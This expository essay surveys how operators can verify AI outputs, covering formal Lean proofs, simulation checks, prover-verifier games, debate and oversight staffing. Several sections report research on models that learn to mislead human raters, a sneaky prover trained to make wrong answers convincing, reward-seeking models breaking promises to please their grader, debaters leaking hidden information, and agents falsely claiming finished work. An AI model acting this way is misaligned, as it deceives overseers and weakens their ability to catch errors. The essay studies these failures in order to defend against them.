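Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Nobody can confirm this by substituting numbers, because it covers infinitely many cases. Wiles's proof, published in 1995, is 129 pages long. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents spent 11 days rewriting a version of it in Lean, a *proof assistant*, or program that checks every logical step of a proof. The result has about 13 million lines.

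A person can accept the theorem without reading those lines, because Lean checks every proof with its *kernel*, a small program that applies fixed logical rules. As long as the kernel works correctly, it doesn't matter how the AI found the proof or whether its comments about the proof are honest.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how the team checked the proof. The agents' platform had marked the theorem "Proved", but it had checked each of 29,511 intermediate theorems separately, assuming the statements each one relied on. The team therefore recompiled them all and built the whole proof as a single project. The build would have failed if the proof had left a gap or used any assumption beyond Lean's three standard axioms. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement matched a reference version, and an independently written proof-checking kernel accepted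 every step. On the evening the platform marked the theorem proved, one agent had written that the honest description was still "pending the independent re-check".

Review by other agents was less reliable than the proof-checking kernel. One agent approved a false lemma because, as it later wrote, it had argued a case instead of computing it. Another agent computed the case and found a counterexample. The kernel would not have accepted a proof of the false lemma, so the mistake could have wasted time but could not have made the result wrong.

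A mark of approval from Lean can still mislead someone who checks nothing else. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) shows a tiny bogus proof with the blue ticks that indicate success. The proof uses a bug in how Lean sliced text. According to the function's logical definition, a certain slice was empty, but the compiled program returned the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and anything can be proved from a contradiction. The kernel was not at fault, because the proof had used an option that accepts the results of compiled programs. A command that lists a proof's assumptions shows this as a fourth axiom, so an operator who can't follow any of the mathematics can still run the command and check whether it lists more than three axioms.

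Independent kernels reduce the remaining risk because they are unlikely to share a bug. People relied on this kind of checking again in November, when Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a roughly 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the organisation that develops Lean expressed full confidence in the proof the next day.

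Someone who accepts a theorem this way learns little about why it is true. When asked to assess the Fermat proof, Claude called it "not readable as mathematics". Anthropic holds that a formal proof should not replace an explanation people can follow, although formal proofs may be the only way to keep up with the number of AI results.

#### A proof that machines checked and experts read

The 2008 Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers can't be exponentially faster than ordinary ones at problems whose input is random. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with an Anthropic model. Infobae's *Una startup dice que una IA inédita de Anthropic resolvió un problema* (2026) reports that two independent implementations of Lean checked the four main theorems and found no gaps or added assumptions.

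The company also showed the proof to four Stanford researchers who had proved a special case in August. According to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*, Scott Aaronson, one of the two scientists who posed the conjecture, wrote that he did not fully understand the proof but considered it correct. He cited the Lean check and the experts who had explained the result. Much like an operator, he knew the question very well but relied on others for the answer. The experts understood the argument, so they could also notice any mismatch between the formal theorem and the original question.

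| Result | What the checker does | What the checker still relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian counterexample | Substitutes three points and calculates a determinant | Own arithmetic or a computer algebra program |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Reads a one-line statement, lists the axioms and runs the kernels | The kernels and the definitions in the statement |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture | Does the same, and asks experts who have read the proof | The kernels, the definitions and the experts' judgment |

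### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement someone typed, but not that the statement is what they meant. Infobae reports that, according to the files for the Aaronson-Ambainis proof, a human reader has to confirm that the Lean statement is equivalent to the published conjecture. The accompanying paper is not machine-checked either, and one of its theorems depends on a result by other researchers that nobody has formalized.

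This is a small worry for Fermat's theorem, because people wrote the one-line goal and the definitions of whole numbers and powers are simple. But the goal must exclude zero, which Lean counts as a natural number. Otherwise the statement would be false, since 0³ + 1³ = 1³. That mistake would at least have become obvious when nobody could prove the theorem.

A mistake in the other direction is more dangerous because it makes a statement easy to prove. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a controller never lets the pressure in a tank exceed a limit, and writes this as "limit − pressure ≥ 0". If both quantities are natural numbers, Lean evaluates 5 − 8 as 0, so the statement is true at any pressure. Lean would correctly accept a proof that doesn't depend on what the controller does. The engineer could catch this by trying the statement on a tank known to be over its limit, where it should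 be false.

A theorem's name can also mislead. The Fermat proof includes theorems by Ribet and Mazur only in the restricted forms it needs, and the project's documentation includes a warning not to cite them as the general theorems. The restrictions can't weaken the final result, because Lean checks the whole chain down to the reference statement. But someone who saw "Mazur's theorem: proved" on a progress screen could easily think the general theorem had been proved.

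With a formal proof, the operator still has to read the statement and its definitions instead of millions of lines, and someone who doesn't know the subject may not be able to do even that. Zhang and colleagues note the same limit on their own guarantees, which apply to the claim as formalized.

### Testing a recommendation in a simulator

Operators seldom have a theorem about their plant, but they may have a *digital twin*, a computer model of the equipment on which they can test a recommendation before acting on it. Ko and Lin (2026), in *From Human Intent to Strategy Decisions*, built such a check for four simulated lines on which robots sort surgical instruments for a hospital's sterilization department.

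An operator types a request, for example for line 1 to sort at least 90 instruments an hour. A language model turns it into a structured specification, and the system generates three candidate plans. A simulator runs each plan, other software discards any that break a fixed constraint, and the operator decides whether to adopt the best remaining plan. In this example, one plan reached 91.6 an hour, and the system recommended it. For a request of at least 120 an hour on every line, all three plans fell short, so the system recommended none and prompted the operator for a different target.

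| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| First useful response, which might be only a question | 12.94 seconds |
| Simulation, not counting the simulator's startup | 164.39 seconds |
| Request to final record | 607.69 seconds |

Ten minutes is reasonable for next week's schedule, but it is half the time the Davis-Besse crew took to shut the block valve. The figures also exclude the time a person needs to read the results. Ko and Lin recommend the method for changes that can be simulated in advance.

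#### Simulating the wrong request

The system behaved as expected in 18 of 28 test cases. It completed only three of ten requests for a new plan without manual help. It stopped seven of eight invalid inputs. It accepted the eighth, a target for a line numbered −2, and the process ended only when the test script cancelled it.

The most instructive failure began with a request to prioritize instruments other than scissors, which the language model translated as first come, first served. The simulator ran this wrong rule and reported no deviation from the priority rule, which was true only of the rule it had been given. The plan failed later only because it was too slow. If it had been faster, the operator could have received a recommendation that had passed the simulation but followed a rule nobody had requested.

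Such mistranslations were common. All 12 structured outputs that the researchers checked for format were valid, but 13 of the 27 cases they checked for meaning failed. In a separate comparison, three language models each handled one request three times. All nine outputs had the right format, but only two had the right meaning. Of the other seven, four applied a target for one line to all four lines, and three were unnecessary requests for clarification.

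This is a more ordinary form of the mathematicians' problem of the mistyped statement, and an operator can deal with it more easily. The researchers recommend comparing the lines, instruments and priority rule in the specification with those in the original request before running the simulation. Software could display the rule in plain words from a fixed template, without using the language model again. An operator who asked for scissors to go last would probably notice if the software displayed "first come, first served" instead.

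#### What the simulator leaves out

Even a correctly translated plan has been tested only in simulation. On average, 97.5% of the instruments whose positions the software checked landed within 6 centimetres of their targets. This figure measures how consistently the simulated robot placed them, not how a real robot would perform. The twin does not establish whether a gripper would damage an instrument, whether the contact forces are right, whether instruments come out sterile, or whether a real system would detect a tangle. Ko and Lin had no physical line to compare the twin with. They also warn that if several later checks use the same biased simulation, the same mistake may pass all of them.

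Nobody knows how often a simulator approves a bad plan. A wrong matrix product passes one of Freivalds' checks at most half the time, but no such limit is known for simulations. To estimate the rate, engineers would have to simulate plans that are known to fail on real equipment and count how many the simulator approves.

The study can't show how well operators use this evidence either, because the researchers acted as the operators and then judged the results themselves. All four records that reached their final human review passed, but these came from only three simulation runs.

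A simulation also depends on its starting point. If a simulator at Three Mile Island had taken the valve's position from the command signal, it would have started with the valve closed and predicted that the reactor would keep its coolant. Because the real pressure was falling, a crew that compared the prediction with the gauges would have had a reason to doubt the valve's indicator light, but the simulation alone would not have shown that the valve was open.

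## Models that help the operator judge

Few answers come with a formal proof, and few operators have a simulator to test answers with, so they usually have to judge an answer by what the system writes about it. How well they can do this depends a lot on whether training has taught the system to write answers that are easy to check or only answers that are easy to accept.

### Training on human approval

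Companies train language models partly on people's ratings of their answers. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict the ratings, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It rewards answers that look right to the rater, and giving a correct answer is often the easiest way to achieve that. But when a question is too hard for the rater to check, a hidden mistake doesn't lower the score, and a persuasive defence of a wrong answer scores as highly as a correct answer.

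Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. People had three minutes to decide which option was right. In the second, a model wrote a program, and students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write and run their own tests.

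RLHF raised the share of answers that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points, but barely changed how many were right. With one of the reward models for the reading task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. People then judged only 41.5% of the reading answers correctly, which is worse than random guessing. In the programming task, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

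The models learned to mislead people without being told to. In the reading task, they learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to argue consistently for false conclusions. In the programming task, Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests, because they had noticed that people usually tried two or three simple ones. The model learned to write faulty programs that still passed the tests people thought of. Its programs also became harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that reviewers look for. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did no better than chance on these models.

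The models were small even for 2024, so the result is a poor guide to how large the effect is today. The reviewers also had only minutes, but this is less of a problem here because operators often have only minutes too.

### Models that side with their grader

A model can pick up misleading habits from RLHF without learning anything about who rates it. It can also learn about its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, and optimize directly for a high score. Such a model behaves just like one whose goal is to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend.

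Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell whether a model follows its developers or its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should keep the promise more often if the model follows its developers, and the second should if it follows the grader.

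The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points during its training for capabilities.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause its dishonesty. It became honest when it learned that the grader rewards honesty, and it mostly ignored what the leadership wanted. The same trend appeared in harmless coding style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users and developers during training. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and developers, its choices changed comparatively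 little over the same training.

These versions had no safety training, so the percentages don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The grader in the documents was also a program, not a person. But when an operator's approvals are used in training, the operator is part of the grader, and a model that aims for approval has a reason to write whatever that operator will approve. Some researchers suspect that rewarding apparent success also causes agents' false claims to have finished their work.

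### A helpful prover, a sneaky prover and a small verifier

One remedy is to train the model against a reader who learns from being fooled. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They wanted solutions with high *legibility*, meaning that a less capable reader can easily check the reasoning. Their prover is a large model that writes solutions, and their verifier is a much smaller one that scores how likely each solution is to be right. The training goes in rounds:

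1. The researchers train the verifier on an equal mix of right and wrong solutions, so that it learns to give the right ones higher scores.
2. They train the prover in two roles, which its instructions assign at random. The *helpful* prover earns reward for right solutions that convince the verifier, and the *sneaky* prover for wrong solutions that convince it.
3. They add the new solutions to the verifier's training material, return both models to their starting points and begin the next round.

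The verifier gradually encounters more kinds of deception during training. The helpful prover has to write solutions that a small model can distinguish from the sneaky prover's best attempts. This training aims for soundness and completeness in practice but doesn't guarantee either.

The reward that worked best was

R = c × h × V if V > 0, and R = −1 otherwise

Here V is the verifier's score for the solution minus its average score for the prover's other attempts at the same problem in the same role. c is 1 for a right solution and −1 for a wrong one, and h is 1 in the helpful role and −1 in the sneaky role. A solution from the helpful prover that scores 0.8 above average earns 0.8 if it is right and −0.8 if it is wrong. A solution that scores below average earns −1 even if it is right, so correctness affects the reward only when a solution scores above average.

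Kirchner and colleagues also tried a rule that put being correct ahead of being convincing, but the verifier did not become steadily harder to fool. They think the two provers quickly settled into different styles, so the verifier could tell them apart by style without learning to check the mathematics.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler over the rounds. In an early solution to a problem about exam times, it added 45 and 90 to get 110, converted three hours to 150 minutes, and subtracted 110 from 150 to get 33. A later problem involved two people sharing the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, with paint at $50 a gallon and each gallon covering 400 square feet. The prover divided 1,150 by 400 and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The rest of its reasoning followed correctly from that number: it rounded up to four gallons and concluded that each person pays $100. They actually need three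 gallons and pay $75 each.

#### What people could check in 45 seconds

Kirchner and colleagues then showed solutions to 75 people, who had 45 seconds to decide whether each one was right, and collected 15,983 judgments. A prover trained only to get correct answers became very good at the problems, but its solutions grew long, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became unintelligible. People judged them less accurately and more slowly than solutions from the untrained prover.

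With the helpful prover, by contrast, people became faster and more accurate as the rounds went on. By the end they could check its solutions as well as those of the untrained prover, and it got many more problems right. None of these people had taken part in the training. The researchers were surprised that writing for a small model also made the solutions easier for people to check.

The evidence about the sneaky prover is much weaker. People judged its solutions less accurately from round to round, which would fit the idea that what fools a small verifier also fools people. But this result came from an earlier pilot with ten people, who saw the rounds in order over about a month and may have grown tired. Kirchner and colleagues call the pilot potentially flawed.

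The verifier also has to be the right size. The method worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. When it had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions became nonsense. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool, perhaps because the prover could predict its mistakes. If people resemble small verifiers in this respect too, the method may stop helping once the model is sufficiently more capable than its readers.

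It also requires problems with known answers, because the researchers have to know which solutions to reward. They used a single set of fairly easy problems. An operator most needs legible reasoning about questions whose answers nobody knows yet, and the study did not test whether the training also leads models to write checkable solutions to those.

### Separating the solver from the translator

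The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the other. This gap is large, and a company choosing between the two models will be tempted to sell the more accurate one.

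Kim and Lee developed a way around this that Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a *solver* only to get right answers and then leave it unchanged. A second model, the *translator*, rewrites each solution in a form that a small verifier can check, but must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator, which has the correct answer, writes convincing solutions that reach wrong answers. The verifier learns from both translators' solutions.

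| Model | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier training | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so almost no accuracy was lost. The comparison with ordinary prover-verifier training is less impressive than it looks, because that prover had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee say this could be another main cause of that prover's low accuracy.

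They also did not test whether people could check the translated solutions. They observed that the solutions became shorter and more structured, but Wen and colleagues' experiment shows that answers can look good without being correct.

The design also creates a new problem, because the translator has to present the solver's answers even when they are wrong, which was about 43% of the time. As Kim and Lee note in their proof, the faithful translator then has the same task as the sneaky one, which is to make a wrong answer convincing. Their reward rule does not prevent this, because it penalises a convincing version of a wrong answer less than an unconvincing one. The verifier or the operator therefore has to catch the solver's errors.

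A translated solution also doesn't have to describe how the solver reached its answer. This hardly matters in mathematics, but it makes the method unsuitable for an agent's report on its own work.

### Debate and consultancy

Another way to help the operator judge answers is *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers, and a less capable judge, such as the operator, decides between them. Irving and his colleagues hoped that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie, which would give the debater with the right answer an advantage even if the judge could not have found that answer alone.

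Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which one model, the consultant, argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. They typically assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. The judge's position resembles that of a person rating a single answer in RLHF, who hears nothing from the other side.

#### People as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, recruited online. Participants answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again.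 Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

Among people who read a debate and judged it alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance, but people became more confident.

The 507 judgments cover all five experiments, but the main result rests on far fewer. Its percentages correspond to 38 correct answers out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. This group also happened to start well below 50%, so guessing at random the second time would probably have raised their accuracy to about 50% anyway. On its own, the final 57.6% is not clearly above chance or above the 48.8% for consultancy. Better evidence for the effect comes from another of the experiments, where people who read a debate before discussing it in a group improved by a similar amount. Together, the two sets of people were right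 61.3% of the time after reading, which would be hard to explain by luck.

People were still wrong almost four times in ten. But their confidence was somewhat related to whether they were right, unlike in the agent-review interface that made people as sure of wrong results as of right ones. Judgments that people made with at least 75% confidence were right 74% of the time. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy further.

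#### AI models as judges

Companies would like weaker AI models to do this judging, because people are slow and expensive. Carro and colleagues tried it and got mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and three other large models hardly changed. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, more than chance could explain. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be chance.

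The researchers also instructed some judges to start from a false belief about the topic, to imitate people with misconceptions. After the debates, accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4. Those judges may have been following their instructions instead of weighing the arguments, so the results are weak evidence of how a model would treat a belief of its own.

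Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked more closely at when an AI judge benefits from debate, using competitive programming problems and abstract puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test. One model proposes a solution, and a second copy of the same model, the *critic*, agrees or disagrees with it. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is right. Neither copy has to defend an answer it considers wrong. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its own solution without a critic.

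The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's F1 score, averaged over right and wrong solutions. It also shows how often judges who reached a correct verdict had worked through the problem themselves instead of just summarising what the other models wrote.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
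| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 to 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

In the three successful pairings, the judge accepted wrong solutions less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points, without rejecting noticeably more right ones. In signal detection terms, the critic raised the judge's sensitivity instead of just shifting its criterion. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treats its objections as claims to check. The gpt-oss judge largely stopped checking once it had a critic to quote, much as people do when they rely on an assistant.

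This is a reasonable hypothesis, but five pairings are too few to establish it as a rule. Both conditions held in the three pairings where debate helped and both failed in the other two, so we can't tell from this study which matters more. The models that benefited were also the more capable ones.

A shorter version worked just as well. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument changed few verdicts. In the code experiments, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the benefit came from the criticism rather than the extra computing. For an operator with little time, a single objection from a good critic may help as much as a long debate.

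#### When simple help does not help

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about people. They gave 192 participants questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of the constructed language Lojban. Participants could question an older OpenAI model for as long as they liked, and they knew it was usually but not always right. The model's own answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

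Before talking to the model, participants got 55% of the questions right. Afterwards they got 71% right, which was significantly worse than the 75% they would have scored by accepting every answer the model gave. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. These people scored 73% and the others 69%, but the study found no reliable overall benefit from reading the arguments.

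When the model was wrong, people who had read the arguments on both sides were clearly more accurate than people who had not. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating. The same people also moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the study found no sign that they had become better at judging when to do so. Reading both sides may mainly have made them more cautious, which would still be useful in a control room.

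Some participants also caught errors by questioning the model. Participants overruled a wrong answer 72 times. In 40 of these cases, they got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model had given the right answer during the conversation.

In a second study, participants could check the model's answers online, and half also got the model's advice on how to research the question. Both groups became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones, and the advice gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues then reexamined an earlier study in which people and a model together had done better than either alone. They found that the people had probably contributed facts the model lacked. More capable models will lack fewer such facts, so this advantage will shrink.

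### Why the experiments disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measure success against different baselines. In Carro and colleagues' version of consultancy, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores 50%. In Recchia and colleagues' study, a judge who always agrees scores 75%. A method can easily beat 50% and still fall short of 75%. The 75% baseline is closer to an operator's situation because real systems are usually right.

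Access to evidence explains more of debate's advantage over consultancy. In experiments from 2023 and 2024, debaters could read and quote a story that the judge could not see, and debate clearly beat consultancy. Each debater had a reason to supply whatever the other left out. When judges could see the story too, the advantage shrank. Much of the early success may have come from debaters finding evidence rather than from judges weighing it better.

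Carro and colleagues did not hide any documents, but their human judges knew little about the topics and could learn from the debates. Most of the facts in the debates were probably in the AI judges' training data, and most of the larger models were already right at least 84% of the time. The AI judges therefore had little to gain from the debates, which could still lead them to abandon a right answer. This would explain why the debates helped people more than they helped AI models that seem better informed.

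Whether a critic helps the judge also depends on the type of question. A critic can name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can work through that input. A judge who doesn't know Lojban can't check a claim about its grammar in the same way, and has to decide which explanation sounds better. At Three Mile Island, a critic that pointed to the hot drain piping would have given the crew something to check, while one that only disagreed with the indicator light would have left them with two conflicting reports about the valve.

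No single study varied the evidence, the type of question and the gap in ability separately, so these explanations are tentative. The gap in ability is the hardest to assess. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when the debaters are somewhat, but not vastly, more capable than the judge. The results from their own human judges, who presumably faced the largest gap, fit this suggestion badly.

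### Steering a judge with true evidence

Even if the judge in a debate reaches the right verdict and neither debater states anything false, the debaters still choose which true facts to present, in what order and in what words. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that a debater can use this freedom to pursue a second aim. In their example, a debater can prove that a bridge is unsafe using evidence that also suggests the damage came from neglected maintenance. The verdict about the bridge is right, but the judge now also suspects the maintenance crew, although nobody argued that point and the opponent had no reason to answer it.

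They analyse this in a mathematical model of debate about a long computation. At each step, one debater estimates the probability that the next digit is a 1, and the opponent can challenge any estimate. The judge tests only the challenged estimate and must allow a small error because even honest estimates are never exact. A debater with a second aim can exploit this tolerance by making every estimate slightly too high if some hidden fact is true and slightly too low if it is false.

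If each shift Δ is small enough, an honest opponent almost never has grounds for a successful challenge, and the debater's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information that the transcript reveals about the hidden fact still grows in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until the transcript has revealed nearly everything about it. An oracle that hides a message in the unnecessary steps of a correct proof poses the same problem.

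The leak in this model is slow. With the protocol's constants, the shift must stay below about 1/2,400, so Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. But each step is a single digit of a computation, and a large computation has a great many steps. In an ordinary debate about a bridge, one well-chosen photograph could have a far larger effect.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent bias as well as a single bad estimate. The judge averages the errors over the last W steps, keeping their signs. Unbiased errors go in both directions and mostly cancel, while a constant bias remains. The smallest bias this check can reliably catch is proportional to 1/√W. In their protocol, catching the largest bias that the original rules are proved to tolerate takes a window of 256 steps, and catching one a tenth as large takes 25,600. An unbiased debater with a true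 claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while one whose bias is large enough to catch wins less than 1% of the time.

This method requires the judge to check every estimate in the window instead of just one. It also detects only bias that stays in the same direction. A debater could alternate high and low estimates in a pattern that reveals the hidden fact, and the average error would still be close to zero.

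The mathematics also measures only how much a transcript reveals about a fact the debater knows, not whether a person comes away with a false impression. In the bridge example, a debater could mislead the inspector by choosing photographs that hint at neglected maintenance when a flood caused the damage. The proposed check can't be applied here because it compares estimates with the true probabilities of the computation, which nobody has for a choice of photographs. The opponent would have a reason to mention the flood in a separate debate about the cause, but an inspector would only know to ask for one after noticing the hints.

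## What human approval is worth when the answer cannot be fully checked

Operators often have to approve answers that nobody has fully checked. The operator in the first worked example approved 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Their approval raises the odds that an answer is right from 19 to 1 to about 43 to 1, because it multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.40, or 2.25. Approval from someone who approves everything carries no information, so the odds stay at 19 to 1.

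### Oversight and control

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish *control* from *oversight*, terms that people often use interchangeably. Control operates before or during a system's work and is meant to prevent failures, for example by limiting a pump's speed in software or requiring a person's consent before the system acts. Oversight is mostly management work or review after the event, such as an audit or an accident report. It is used to find failures, repair damage and give companies a reason to be careful.

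The distinction between oversight and control is blurred. Manheim and Homewood also count live monitoring as oversight, although a monitor who steps in is then exercising control. An inspector at the end of an automated production line could be overseeing the line or be part of its control system, depending on where managers draw the boundary. EU law uses the term "human oversight" for both.

A person who approves an agent's summary before the agent acts formally has control, because the agent can't act without their consent. But human control works only if the person can recognise a failure. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include people merely to tick a box, and an operator who can't check the summary is in much the same position. They can refuse, but they have no basis for choosing which reports to refuse, so the real control lies with whoever set the agent's permissions. If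 someone later compares a sample of approved summaries with the logs, that is oversight, which comes too late to stop the first bad action but may prevent others.

Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes a case in which human control was only nominal. In Iraq in 2003, the US Patriot missile system classified a British and an American aircraft as threats, and its operators fired on them, killing three people. According to a later analysis, the causes were unwarranted trust in the classifications, and training that put too little emphasis on verifying them independently.

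Approval also records who was responsible. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with designers or organisations.

### How many reports people can check

Suppose AI agents file 200 reports an hour and properly checking one takes six minutes. Checking them all would take 20 people working without breaks. Doing this around the clock would take 84 people working 40-hour weeks, not counting cover for holidays or sick leave. One operator working alone could check ten reports an hour, or 5% of them. An operator who had to approve all 200 would have 18 seconds for each.

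The operator could check a random 5% of reports and let the rest through. Suppose 2% of reports are wrong, or four an hour, and a check catches a wrong report 60% of the time. The operator will then find about one wrong report every eight hours, while about 31 others go through. Random sampling at this rate therefore stops very few errors and gives only a rough estimate of how often the agents are wrong. If 80 checks over an eight-hour shift found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3.7% with checks that catch every error, but 6.1% with checks that miss 40% of them.

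With *escalation*, software chooses which reports a person sees. Yang and colleagues' detector, which compares agents' claims with the records of their work, caught 87% of false claims and wrongly flagged about 2% of true ones. A filter that did as well on whole reports would flag about eight an hour, of which three or four would be wrong. One operator could check them all and have time for two random checks.

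Manheim and Homewood suggest a simple measure for comparing such arrangements:

Share of failures put right = coverage × detection × remediation

Coverage here is the share of wrong reports that reach a person, detection is the share of those that the person recognises as wrong, and remediation is the share of recognised errors that someone can still fix. The table assumes 60% detection and 90% remediation throughout.

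| Arrangement | People needed | Coverage | Wrong reports put right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 1 | 5% | 2.7% |
| Filter and escalation | 1 | 87% | 47% |
| Full review | 20 | 100% | 54% |

One person with a good filter does nearly as well as 20 people without one, but that advantage may not hold. If 37% of reports contained a false claim, as in the everyday coding sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, the filter would flag about 68 reports an hour, enough to occupy seven people. Agents could also learn to write false reports that the filter misses.

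The two random checks an hour guard against this, as long as the operator draws them from the unflagged reports. Over 20 shifts, they total 320. If the checks were perfect and found no errors, the operator could conclude that fewer than 1% of the unflagged reports were wrong. A sudden change in the agents' behaviour could still go unnoticed for weeks.

### The irony of automation

These calculations assume that the reviewer keeps catching 60% of errors. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an *irony of automation* that makes this doubtful. Automation takes over the routine work through which operators learn a system's behaviour and keep up their skills, and leaves them the rare cases it can't handle, which demand the most skill. As the automation improves, operators get less practice before they need to intervene.

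Morrow and Hughes Green, both psychologists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, expect new reactors to make this problem worse (*The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants*, 2026). Operators used to build expertise by working the controls and noticing unusual sounds and vibrations. In advanced designs they may watch screens and do little by hand, with long quiet periods broken by sudden surges of work when something goes wrong. Morrow and Hughes Green recommend regular training and realistic simulation, so that operators practise the rare actions they might have to take.

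People who work without time pressure can lose skills too. Stein suggests that experts who use AI to review reactor safety documents over months may become complacent, forget how to do the review by hand, or each assume that a colleague has checked. There is little direct evidence yet, because nuclear regulators have not used such tools much.

Stein therefore relies partly on medicine. In one randomized study, accurate AI advice raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased advice did not help significantly, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level. The study shows that bad advice immediately harms the accuracy of people who still have their skills, but it doesn't show that skills decline with AI use.

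#### Whether overseeing AI wears down the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using an agent makes a person less likely to catch its mistakes. The agent keeps asking for approval until the user stops reading the requests closely. The user also no longer does the underlying task, and so gets less practice in the reasoning needed to spot a mistake.

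Experienced developers who oversaw coding agents relied on an agent's plan to predict what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other users described approving an agent's steps as stultifying. In an early study of essay writing, people who used a language model had weaker connectivity between brain regions.

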